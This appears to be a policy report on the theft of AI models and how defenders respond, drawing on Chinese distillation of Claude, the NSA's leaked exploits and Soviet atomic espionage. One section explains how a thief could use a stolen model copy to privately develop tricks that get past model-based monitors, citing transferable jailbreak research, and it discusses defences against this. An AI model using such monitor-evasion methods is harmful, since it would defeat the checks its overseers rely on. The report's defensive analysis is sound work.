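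Anthropic also shared technical indicators, such as signs of the networks the copiers used, with other developers, cloud providers and the authorities. These help the recipients find the same activity on their own systems, whether or not anyone has identified who is behind it. Sharing remains patchy. A copier can spread its requests across OpenAI's own service, Microsoft's cloud and Amazon's, so that each company sees only a fragment. Amazon promises its cloud customers that it will not show their questions and answers to the models' developers. The three agencies called for more sharing in September, but did not say who should organise it or what legal protection participants would have.

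The agencies also recommended giving suspected distillers subtly worse answers without telling them, a milder form of planting faulty material for a thief to steal. This too requires only suspicion. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objected that customers wrongly suspected would get worse answers and have no way of finding out.

### How Washington responded

The government used the names less than its accusations might suggest, and its strictest new measure did not depend on them. Since 19 November 2026, a Commerce Department rule has used licensing requirements to restrict Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in data centres abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The rule targets a way around the controls on importing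 chips, and the government could have adopted it even if nobody had distilled Claude.

Proposals to keep Chinese models out of the American government don't depend on proof of distillation either. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes two that were pending in mid-October. The China FIREWALL Act would bar federal agencies from using models made by "foreign entities of concern". A section of the Senate's defence bill would bar the Pentagon from using models from a list of companies, or models derived from them. The companies Zhou mentions include Baidu, Tencent and Huawei, which the three agencies did not accuse. Zhou does not mention StepFun, which the agencies did accuse.

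Punishing distillation itself does require identifying who did it. Osmonbekov (2026) noted in June that existing export controls did not cover large-scale unauthorised distillation. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would direct the government to identify the foreign entities responsible, punish them and deter others. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously on 22 April, the day before Kratsios's memorandum. It then needed to pass the full House and the Senate.

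The executive branch could already put a company on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to it. Listing requires "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the company has acted against American security or foreign policy interests, which is a fairly low standard of proof. Just Security argued that the record against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax appears to meet it. It proposed listing all three, then sanctioning the people and resellers involved, and finally barring the companies from dealing with Americans if they carried on. Each step would depend on the evidence the government could assemble.

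Stan (2026) reported in June, in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the list. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Collins (2026), in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence*, wrote that the case against DeepSeek concerned its help to China's military and intelligence services. Zhou found that by 15 October the government still had not listed any company in response to the distillation allegations.

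More proof might not have changed that decision. In the worked example, a targeted response to a guilty rival was worthwhile because it led to a smaller loss than hardening alone. If officials expect sanctions to do more damage than restraint even when the accusation is true, stronger evidence has no value in deciding whether to impose them. A listing might also have achieved little. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, has been on the Entity List since January 2025 because of its work for the Chinese military. According to the three agencies, it went on to distil American models anyway.

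### Whether the copying slowed

Naming the companies in February did not stop the distillation. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted on 1 May that the White House's plan would frighten Chinese developers, and Anthropic's later reports supported his doubt. In June Anthropic told two senators that Alibaba had conducted 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between April and June through some 25,000 fake accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. By September Anthropic was attributing 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, peaking at nearly 3 million a day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. Anthropic counted almost 200 million exchanges across five campaigns.

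Some of this increase may reflect better detection. The two counts for Alibaba overlap by at least a month, so either the campaign grew very quickly over the summer or Anthropic later found traffic it had missed. But there is no sign in the figures that public accusations deterred the companies.

The technical defences seem to have worked better. Anthropic estimated in October that they had cut the data distillers harvested by 90 to 99%, but it called this early evidence, and only Anthropic can see the traffic. The Business Times offers some outside support. It reported that Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but had not done so by the 26th, and that a person familiar with the matter partly blamed safeguards against distillation. The same person expected the new chip rule to delay the model further, possibly into 2027. Moonshot expected the gap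 between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power, but that would be an effect of the chip rule alone.

On 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model of 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let it match models about three or four times as large. Developers who copy American models can also switch to ones with weaker protection, as Anthropic has warned. Once one Chinese developer's model has acquired an ability, others can distil it from that model without using an American service.

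To achieve these gains, Anthropic turned away paying customers who would have used trillions of tokens, and it described the lost income as meaningful. Some honest developers had to rewrite their software to fit the new restrictions. Even a false-positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly block up to 1,000 of every million legitimate requests, and customers would have to pay for them.

Government action could have much more serious drawbacks. Just Security, which favours sanctions, acknowledged that China could respond by restricting exports of critical minerals, and that the United States has little capacity to refine heavy rare earths. Companies placed on the Entity List have set up new subsidiaries within weeks to get around it. Critics also question whether the developers have much standing to complain. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* noted that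 artists, authors and publishers are suing American AI companies for training on their work without permission.

CNAS replies that policymakers cannot wait for a complete measurement of the harm, and that well-run companies in a fiercely competitive market would be unlikely to spend so much on distillation if it weren't worth the money. That is a good reason to think distillation helped them, but it doesn't establish that it helped them enough to justify a trade conflict. Technical defences are easier to justify because they cost far less and a developer can reverse them if they block too many honest customers.

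### Why a stolen copy would be harder to deal with

The developers were unusually well placed to learn all this, because every question a distiller asked passed through an American company's computers, along with an account name, a payment method and a network address. These details could point to the wrong person, but investigators had millions of exchanges to compare. A stolen copy running in a Chinese data centre would leave no such record, so American intelligence would have to learn about it from an agent, an intercept or a break-in of its own.

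Evidence that a Chinese laboratory was running stolen weights would be much harder to publish than evidence of distillation. Anthropic could describe suspicious prompts and match accounts to Moonshot's senior staff without putting anyone in danger. At worst, it would teach copiers to hide better. A government that revealed what it knew about a model running inside a Chinese laboratory might show Beijing where to look for the source.

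Finally, a developer can cut off a distiller's access, which doesn't undo what the distiller has already learned but makes the next model harder to copy. Someone who has stolen the weights no longer needs the developer's service, so account bans, classifiers and deliberately worse answers wouldn't affect the stolen copy. Of the measures that took effect in 2026, only the chip restrictions could hinder the use of stolen weights, and they apply whether or not anyone can prove a theft.

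## Patching after a theft: the NSA's stolen exploits and Claude Mythos

Defenders can't switch off a stolen model, but they can repair the software that a thief would use it to attack. They need to know about the theft first only if knowing would change what they repair or how fast. In 2017 the NSA knew which of its hacking tools had been stolen, and Microsoft fixed most of the flaws behind them before the thieves published the tools. In 2026 Anthropic and its partners, with no theft to react to, used a restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview, to search their own software for flaws before rivals could build a model as capable.

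### How the NSA's tools got out

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published several NSA hacking tools and offered to auction more. The tools it held back included EternalBlue, an exploit (a program that uses a software flaw) for breaking into Windows computers over a network. The NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, and a former agency hacker compared it to "fishing with dynamite". People at the agency understood the risk. A former official quoted in International Business Times UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?* said the entire Department of Defense would be vulnerable if a target turned the exploit against the United States.

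The tools published in August attacked firewalls, the devices that filter traffic into a network. Joseph Menn and John Walcott of Reuters reported the following month that the NSA had known before publication that somebody might have the tools. It had adjusted its sensors to detect rivals such as China and Russia using them. Because it saw no attacks on American or allied targets, it did not feel obliged to warn the manufacturers at once.

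In January 2017 the Shadow Brokers advertised a collection of Windows tools by name. The national security blog emptywheel (2017) later counted at least 96 days in which the NSA could have warned Microsoft before the tools came out. Officials told the *Washington Post* that the agency did warn the company at some point. Microsoft postponed its February security update, and on 14 March it issued bulletin MS17-010, which fixed the flaws that EternalBlue and several related tools exploited in all supported versions of Windows. The Shadow Brokers published the tools on 14 April.

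Microsoft had given a different account on the day of the release, when it said that nobody except reporters had contacted it about the materials. Both accounts could be true if the NSA reported the flaws without mentioning the stolen files. An NSA official quoted by MIT Technology Review in 2020 said that the agency had long submitted flaws to companies but had "never permitted attribution". A software company can fix a flaw without knowing how the person who reported it learned of the danger. The NSA could therefore act on the theft without revealing what it knew about the thieves.

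### An exact repair that many people did not install

The NSA still had its own copies of the tools, so it could tell Microsoft which flaws they used. Microsoft did not have to search all of Windows or guess what the thieves might try. Anyone who had installed the March update was safe from EternalBlue when it became public, and Fortune (2017) wrote that the release of the tools had landed "with the soft thud of a dud". But according to Fortune, Microsoft cautioned that Windows versions it no longer maintained might still be exposed.

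On 12 May attackers whom the American and British governments later identified as North Korean released WannaCry, ransomware that locked files and demanded payment. It used EternalBlue to spread by itself. It infected more than 300,000 computers in at least 150 countries, according to International Business Times' *WannaCry Ransomware Attack*. Cyence, a company that models cyber risk, estimated the losses at $4 billion. The National Audit Office found that the attack disrupted 80 of England's 236 hospital trusts, and the health department later put the cost at £92 million.

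The security company Kaspersky found that about 98% of the infected computers ran Windows 7, for which the fix had been available for 59 days. The National Health Service's digital agency had told hospitals on 17 March and again on 28 April to install it, but the health department had no formal way to check whether they had.

NotPetya followed on 27 June, 105 days after the patch. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military, which had aimed the attack at Ukraine. NotPetya combined EternalBlue and another stolen NSA tool with passwords it collected as it spread, so it could move from one unpatched computer to patched ones. Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* that the White House put the damage at more than $10 billion. The drug maker Merck lost about $870 million and the shipping company Maersk up to $300 million.

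The NSA reportedly warned Microsoft but not the public. Until the Shadow Brokers published the exploit on 14 April, administrators who worried that the update might break a hospital scanner had little reason to treat it as more urgent than Microsoft's other critical fixes. A public warning in March might have persuaded some of them, though it could also have prompted criminals to look for the flaw. It would not have persuaded everyone, since hundreds of thousands of computers were still unpatched four weeks after the exploit was published. In CyberScoop's *The leaked NSA hacking tool that will wreak havoc*, former American intelligence officials and other experts said that EternalBlue would trouble defenders for years.

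### A Chinese group had a similar tool a year earlier

In May 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese espionage group it called Buckeye had been using a variant of an NSA tool since March 2016, five months before the Shadow Brokers appeared and a year before Microsoft's patch. Buckeye's first known targets were in Hong Kong and Belgium.

Buckeye used two Windows flaws to deliver the tool. MS17-010 fixed one of them in 2017. Symantec found the other in 2018 and reported it to Microsoft, which fixed it in March 2019. The targeted repair of 2017 had therefore fixed the flaws exploited by the files that the NSA knew the Shadow Brokers had, but not the second flaw, which a rival with a related tool had been using.

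Symantec thought Buckeye had probably not stolen any files. Differences between its version of the tool and the leaked one suggested that Buckeye had watched an NSA attack on its own network and rebuilt the tool from the traces. Even a thorough investigation of the Shadow Brokers might never have revealed this. The case also weakens the NSA's reported argument in 2016 that a lack of visible attacks was a reason to wait. Although the NSA's sensors were looking for different tools, the case shows that a rival could use American techniques for years before anyone said so publicly.

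A stolen AI model is a harder problem than a stolen exploit. EternalBlue worked only against particular flaws, and patching them made it useless. But whoever holds a model that can find flaws can use it to search any program for new ones.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public, because it could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company instead gave the model to organisations that could use it to repair widely used software. The eleven launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to groups that look after open-source software, which volunteers often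 maintain.

The model had already found flaws that people and automated tests had missed. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in the video program FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

Anthropic reported that by 22 May the partners had found more than ten thousand flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its systems, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 partner organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and health care.

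In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier rejected the claim that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws and complained that Anthropic withheld the details needed to judge its figures. Mozilla compared Mythos with an older Anthropic model, so its results don't resolve his objection. The UK's AI Security Institute provides better evidence for Anthropic. It found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks. If other models could find nearly as many flaws, a thief would have gained less from Mythos, and defenders would have gained less from knowing that it had been stolen.

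### Eight flaws reported for each one fixed

Anthropic also searched open-source software for flaws and reported them to the maintainers. Its public count shows that repairs followed slowly. The May figures below come from a copy of that count that Coopersmith (2026) posted to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and the November figures come from Anthropic's own page.

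| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over these 23 weeks, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the flaws outstanding in November, even if Anthropic reported no more. The outlook is probably somewhat better than this, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, many of the reports were recent, and some of the 3,225 that Anthropic sent without an outside check will prove mistaken.

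However, the reported flaws were only part of what the models had found. By November they had produced 37,966 candidates. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94% as real, but only 1,862 of the reviewed findings had gone to maintainers. About five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck measured fixes against all the candidates and counted 202 out of 26,153, or 0.8%. This makes the programme look worse than counting only reported flaws would, because nobody can fix a flaw before hearing about it. The unreported flaws still matter, though, because a thief running the same model would be looking for them too.

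The delays came mostly from the work that followed finding a flaw. Somebody had to reproduce each one, judge how serious it was, check that no fix existed and write a report. Maintainers were already struggling with a flood of poor AI-written bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Companies could move faster with their own code. In three weeks, customers of a tool called Claude Security used the public model Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

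Even a finished patch protects only the computers that install it. As Lohn told Congress's advisory commission in April, some systems are hard to shut down or restart, and patches occasionally crash the machines they are meant to protect. Meanwhile, attackers can study a published patch to find the flaw it fixes, and AI makes that faster. Lohn warned that an American lead in finding flaws could therefore give adversaries a "deluge of intrusion tools".

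PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites, went through such a race in October 2026. Researchers using OpenAI and Google models had found two critical flaws, and PHP's maintainers shipped emergency fixes on the 21st, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches*. Word of the flaws had leaked early. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* reported that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others limited access to their sites while they dealt with the problem. Within five days attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, although SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported no sign of widespread attacks by then.

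WannaCry arrived 59 days after Microsoft's patch. The PHP attackers needed less than a week, so defenders can no longer count on the two months they might once have had to install a fix. This did not require a stolen model. The researchers had used models from two American companies, and the website owners who reacted quickly did so because they knew of two particular flaws.

### Using the original to predict the thief

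If a developer learned that a rival had stolen Mythos Preview specifically, the developer could run its own copy on important software, without the safeguards that the thief would remove, and look for vulnerabilities. The results would be the closest defenders could come to the list the NSA was able to give Microsoft.

The prediction would not be exact, because a model can find different flaws each time it examines the same program. But a defender can estimate how much a search has missed. If one run finds 100 flaws and a second finds 80, including 40 that the first also found, then the second run found 40% of the first run's flaws. If it also found 40% of all the flaws within the model's reach, there are about 80 / 0.4 = 200. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking some and counting how many of those they catch again.

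Together, the two runs found 140 different flaws. If the defenders fixed all 140, about 60 would be left, and a thief whose search worked as well as the first run would find about 30 flaws instead of 100. These numbers are invented, and the method tends to underestimate the total because both runs are likely to find the easy flaws and miss the hard ones. But for the same reason, the thief's search would mostly find flaws that the defenders had already fixed.

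A thief could do better than this by training the model further, giving it better tools or letting it search for longer. The defenders could try the same improvements, but they would have to guess which ones the thief had made.

They could also search with the best model available, without needing to know what was stolen. A newer model would probably find most of the flaws the stolen one could, and others, so knowing which version was stolen adds little to the search. It helps more when maintainers have to decide what to fix first. If the stolen version could find only one in five of the 4,458 flaws outstanding in November, maintainers patching 23 a week could fix those in about nine months, whereas fixing all of them would take nearly four years. Evidence of who held the copy and what it was being used to attack might narrow the list further, for example to the software in power stations.

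Nine months would still be too slow to make much use of a head start as short as Anthropic's. On 1 September, less than five months after the launch of Glasswing, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability and that it would at first restrict the most powerful of those abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published in June, that it expected many other developers to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months. Once several companies have such models, knowing that a rival stole one is much less useful for judging what it can attack.

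One kind of theft would allow a repair as exact as Microsoft's: the theft of a developer's list of unfixed flaws. Lohn pointed out that developers hold a backlog of thousands of these flaws, which makes them attractive targets even apart from their models. If investigators established that somebody had copied the backlog, the developer would know every flaw the thief had learned about from it. Maintainers could then patch those flaws first, and the people running the most exposed systems could take precautions until the patches were ready.

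### Retiring a stolen version

A thief can also use a stolen model to find weaknesses in the copies still in service. Companies use models to review code, read email and monitor other software for signs of an attack. An attacker trying to get past such a model would normally have to test tricks on the developer's service, where the developer can notice the failures. A thief with a stolen copy can test tricks in private for months and then try on the real system only one that has already worked on the copy.

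The tricks can also work on related models. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) showed that prompts developed with the weights of open models also got past the safeguards of some closed ones. The prompts worked often on OpenAI's models and rarely on Anthropic's Claude 2. The researchers suggested that the difference arose because one of the open models had learned from ChatGPT's answers. If so, a successor that shares much of its training with the stolen version may share many of its weaknesses.

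A developer that knows which version the thief has can search its own copy for tricks that work, then test how many also work on the proposed replacement. If few do, it can move customers to the replacement. If many do, it has to retrain the replacement to resist them or protect it with separate filters that the thief has not been able to study. For the most sensitive jobs, it can add a monitor from a different family of models, since a trick that works on both models is harder to find.

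Microsoft could fix the flaws used by the stolen exploits one at a time, so it never had to consider withdrawing Windows. A model's weaknesses are spread through its weights, and removing one by retraining may leave others or create new ones. Retirement is therefore a more important option for models than for ordinary software, but it is expensive. Since the public and restricted versions of Anthropic's September model have identical weights, the theft of either would raise the question of whether to retire both.

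On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its two most advanced models. Access resumed on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. The suspension showed that a government can withdraw a leading model almost at once, and that its developer can survive 19 days without it. Permanent retirement would be harder on customers who had built products around the model, and they would want to know the reason for it.

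Retiring a version also doesn't stop the thief from using the stolen copy to attack software or do research. It protects only the people who rely on that version as a guard. A developer cannot justify even that limited step without good evidence about which version was stolen.

### The case for acting without a theft

Defenders can reasonably object that they should be repairing software anyway. Anthropic started Glasswing without waiting for a theft because, it said, other developers would soon have similar models, some of them without adequate safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that on 27 August OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks using AI. That warning applies whether the attackers steal, build or rent a model.

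American officials took the same approach to encryption in December 2026. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects internet data, the companies said in a joint statement published by Anthropic on 5 December. On 2 December, the NSA had told the owners of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. The weaknesses do not affect these newer encryption methods, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. The NSA and two other agencies said in a joint statement that the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat".

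The agencies did not mention a theft, and they had a good reason not to wait for one. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later, so a delay exposes today's secrets even if nobody can decipher them yet. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser also argued that slowing research in the United States would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Experts quoted in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had broken modern encryption, but they advised businesses to move quickly anyway.

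*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that intelligence officials worried China might steal the companies' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. This was one reason the NSA issued its warning sooner than the companies had expected. The officials acted on the possibility alone, as a policy of assumed theft would recommend. Anthropic and OpenAI moved up their own switch to the new encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027.

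These cases show that defenders can start broad repairs without confirmation, but not that all of them will. The NSA knew for five years that EternalBlue would be disastrous in an enemy's hands, and it could have asked Microsoft to fix the flaw at any time. It didn't, because the exploit was producing a great deal of intelligence. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, criticised the stockpiling of exploits after WannaCry and compared the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles, Fortune reported.

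An agency in that position gives up a useful weapon when it reports a secret flaw. Confirming that a rival has stolen the weapon changes the choice, because silence then leaves the agency's own country exposed and the weapon may soon stop working anyway. The NSA's warning to Microsoft is the best evidence in either case that knowledge of a theft led to a repair when suspicion had not. But Buckeye had already been attacking Windows computers with a related tool for a year, which is evidence against waiting for such knowledge. Governments will face the same choice if they keep secret some of the flaws that models like Mythos find.

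### Priority, urgency and permission to disrupt

Most organisations have no secret exploits to protect. They leave flaws unfixed because they have too many and because repairs interrupt their work. Confirmation of a theft mainly helps them decide which repair to move ahead of the others.

The American government already has a rule of this kind. A 2021 directive from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, required civilian agencies to fix flaws on a list by a deadline, usually two weeks for recent ones. A flaw went on the list only if there was reliable evidence that somebody had exploited it. Agencies cannot fix everything at once, and the rule gives them a reason to begin with the flaws that attackers are using. Evidence that a rival was running a stolen model against a particular kind of software could give them a reason to fix that software first, before any attack succeeded.

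Confirmation can also persuade people to accept a disruption they would otherwise refuse. In December 2020, after investigators found that spies had hidden malicious code in updates to SolarWinds Orion, a program for managing networks, CISA ordered agencies to disconnect or power down the affected versions immediately. Officials would have found it hard to justify the same order if they had only suspected that Orion might have a problem, since almost any program might have one. The BBC and Wikimedia likewise restricted access to their own sites once they had two specific flaws to worry about.

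The people who must bear the disruption of patching often don't need to know who the thief is. A hospital needs to know which update to install, how soon, and whether the danger justifies postponing operations. A government could tell it this without naming the rival or revealing a secret source, but the hospital might not act on a bare instruction. Some English hospitals did not act on the two alerts they received before WannaCry.

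Owners of encrypted devices will face the same question, at greater expense, when they move to new encryption. The NSA expects that they will have to replace some devices with encryption built into the hardware because those devices can't be updated. Owners can plan these purchases now, without evidence of a theft. But if the government confirmed that a rival had taken the companies' findings and was close to using them, a bank or ministry would have grounds to disconnect its most exposed devices before the replacements arrived.

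## Soviet atomic espionage and American decisions, 1944 to 1950

Intelligence about a rival can also change how hard a country races to build a weapon. American officials learned in late 1944 that Germany had no atomic bomb, and in September 1949 that the Soviet Union had one. Most of them found out only months later that a physicist on their own bomb project had been passing its secrets to Moscow. The Soviet bomb changed American policy more than the news of the theft did, although historians disagree about how much the theft added.

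### Good news from Strasbourg

The United States began the Manhattan Project, its wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, largely out of fear that Germany would build one first. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, sent scientists and soldiers into Europe behind the advancing armies to find out how far the Germans had got. In November 1944 this group, the Alsos mission, found German research papers in Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, the physicist who led its scientific work, later called them "irrefutable" evidence that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind in reactor research, according to the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*. The Nuclear Museum notes that the Germans had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed.

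The Manhattan Project carried on after Germany gave up trying to build a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, was one of the few who left for that reason. In an account quoted in the biography *Joseph Rotblat*, he said he had stayed because the Germans might still find a shortcut. When he learned towards the end of 1944 that they had given up, he resigned and went back to Britain.

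Secrecy partly explains why so few others followed Rotblat. IEER's *always the target*, by the nuclear policy researcher Arjun Makhijani, says his superiors did not let him discuss his decision with his colleagues. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 1994) wrote that British scientists had concluded by the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get a bomb, but made little effort to alert the Americans, who did not accept what the British did tell them.

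But the people in charge had reasons to continue that had nothing to do with Germany. Makhijani (2025) found in *The Nuclear Road Not Taken* that American planners had apparently ruled out Germany as the first target as early as May 1943, without telling the scientists. Makhijani also reports that work on the bomb sped up after December 1944, and that Groves wrote in April 1945 that the target had "always" been Japan.

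Government advisers were also thinking about the next war. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) describes a committee that recommended on 28 December 1944, weeks after the discovery in Strasbourg, that the United States develop hydrogen bombs once the war was over. At a meeting in May 1945, James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, argued that the United States should push ahead with nuclear research and production as fast as possible to stay in front, while trying to improve relations with the Soviet Union. The others present generally agreed.

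In the earlier worked example, a government with a 30% suspicion of theft gained more from learning that no theft had occurred than from confirming one, because ruling out a theft let it stop paying for defences. The Alsos findings brought no such saving, because nobody in charge had planned to stop the Manhattan Project if Germany turned out to have no bomb.

### Radioactive air over the Pacific

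In September 1947 Dwight Eisenhower, then the army's chief of staff, gave the air force the job of detecting foreign nuclear activity, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. Researchers had been working on ways to pick up the radioactive particles, ground tremors and sound waves from an explosion. The system was barely in place when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949.

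Air samples collected over the North Pacific between 3 and 7 September contained far more radioactive material than normal. The CIA's *Report of Surveilance* (1949), dated 9 September, listed an atomic explosion in Asia as one of several possible causes. The others included a volcano and gases from the American plutonium plant at Hanford, Washington. Scientists could test these explanations against one another because a nuclear explosion produces a distinctive mixture of radioactive elements.

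President Truman announced the explosion on 23 September. He wanted to speak before the Soviet government could boast about it, and the Soviets were shocked to learn that the Americans could detect a test at all, according to the History News Network. Truman had revealed a secret capability, but the United States lost fairly little by it, because a country that explodes a bomb in the open air cannot stop the debris from drifting abroad, even if it knows that somebody is collecting it.

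In October the government approved an expansion of uranium and plutonium production, according to PBS's chronology. The Soviet test strengthened the case for expansion, but the military had already asked for more bombs before it. The test did not lead to general rearmament. Louis Johnson, the defence secretary, kept trimming the military budget despite pressure from Congress and the public, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Making the H-Bomb*.

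### A forecast that left out spies

The Soviet test came between one and four years earlier than American analysts had expected in their latest forecast, revised in July 1949. The following February, the committee responsible for the forecast explained in a memorandum that it had made "no allowance" for successful espionage on the design and construction of the bomb. It said it would have moved the expected date "appreciably" earlier if it had known about the spying. The memorandum is in the CIA's *Venona Part I Documents Illustrating US Response to Soviet Espionage*.

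The committee blamed the FBI for withholding information. The CIA's nuclear energy division had asked the FBI for help on 21 September 1949 and received little of value. Five days later an FBI agent told army codebreakers in a memorandum that Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, was probably a Soviet spy. The committee heard about him only after his arrest in February 1950.

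However, the FBI could not have corrected the July forecast, because it did not identify Fuchs until August or September. Another CIA office made a similar point in *Procurement from FBI of Counterespionage Information Having Positive Intelligence Value* (1950). Nobody seems to have known in detail what Fuchs gave away until the British questioned him a few days before his arrest.

The analysts could have allowed for espionage without knowing the spy's name. Igor Gouzenko, a Soviet code clerk who defected in Canada in 1945, revealed that Soviet intelligence had penetrated the Manhattan Project. The Canadian government published an account of wartime Soviet espionage the next year. In this case, assuming theft would probably have produced a better forecast than waiting for confirmation did.

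Even after Fuchs confessed, officials could only guess how much time the spies had saved the Soviet Union. In April 1951 Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy put the saving at 18 months or more. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway thought the Soviet Union could have built a bomb without the stolen information by 1951 or 1952, roughly two or three years later than it did. In *Venona*, Haynes and Klehr (2017) say only that the Soviet Union got the bomb "several years sooner" and at a substantially lower cost.

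If the analysts had correctly judged how long the Soviets would take on their own, subtracting 18 months would have moved their forecast from between August 1950 and August 1953 to between February 1949 and February 1952. The actual test fell within the second range. But this doesn't confirm the 18-month estimate, because the analysts could also have misjudged Soviet scientists or uranium supplies, and a stolen design saves time only if the lack of a design is what is delaying the programme.

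Some leaks were also more useful than others. In November 1950 Gordon Dean, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, said that thousands of people already knew the size, shape and appearance of the bomb, and that this mattered little. He was worried about people who knew "all about the bomb" and called the Fuchs case "very, very disturbing", according to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* (1950).

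### How repeated random numbers exposed Fuchs

The evidence against Fuchs came from telegrams that Soviet officials in the United States had sent to Moscow during the war. *Venona* (Benson and Warner, 1996), an official collection named after the project's codeword, explains how the Americans came to read them. A Soviet clerk used a codebook to turn a message's words into four-digit numbers, then added random digits from a page of a pad. The recipient subtracted the same digits using an identical page. Nobody can break such a message, even with the codebook, if the clerks never use the page again.

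In early 1942 the Soviet cryptographic centre printed duplicates of more than 35,000 pages of the random digits that clerks added to coded messages to hide them. When two messages used the same digits, an analyst could subtract one message from the other, which cancelled the random digits and left the difference between the two coded texts. For example, if a clerk adds 7 to the digits 4 and 9, dropping any tens, they become 1 and 6, which still differ by 5. Working out the words still took years. In late 1946 the linguist Meredith Gardner, who was rebuilding the codebook, read a 1944 message that listed scientists on the Manhattan Project.

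One telegram described a document that an agent with the cover name REST had handed over on 15 June 1944. Robert Lamphere, the FBI agent who worked with Gardner, matched it to a paper by K. Fuchs in the Atomic Energy Commission's files. Fuchs could have written the paper without leaking it, but other telegrams indicated that REST was British and had a sister in the United States, both of which were true of Fuchs. His name also appeared in an address book belonging to a man implicated in the Canadian spy case, and in a captured German list of communists. In his memorandum of 26 September 1949, Lamphere still wrote only that REST was "thought to be" Fuchs. The codebreakers' summary, AFSA (1950), dates the identification to August.

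### What it cost to protect the codebreaking

American officials would not let prosecutors use the telegrams in court. They had already faced this problem in March 1949, when the FBI arrested Judith Coplon, a Justice Department analyst whom the telegrams had exposed. FBI director J. Edgar Hoover, or possibly someone above him, barred FBI witnesses from mentioning the translations. Lamphere told the court that a reliable "confidential informant" had led him to her. The government later lost both of Coplon's convictions on appeal.

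The British therefore needed Fuchs to confess. They interrogated him in late 1949, and he signed a confession on 27 January 1950, about four months after Lamphere's memorandum. His information led the FBI to his courier, Harry Gold, who confessed in May. Gold helped investigators find David Greenglass, who had been a soldier at Los Alamos. Greenglass confessed in June and implicated his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg. Each confession gave the authorities evidence they could use in public.

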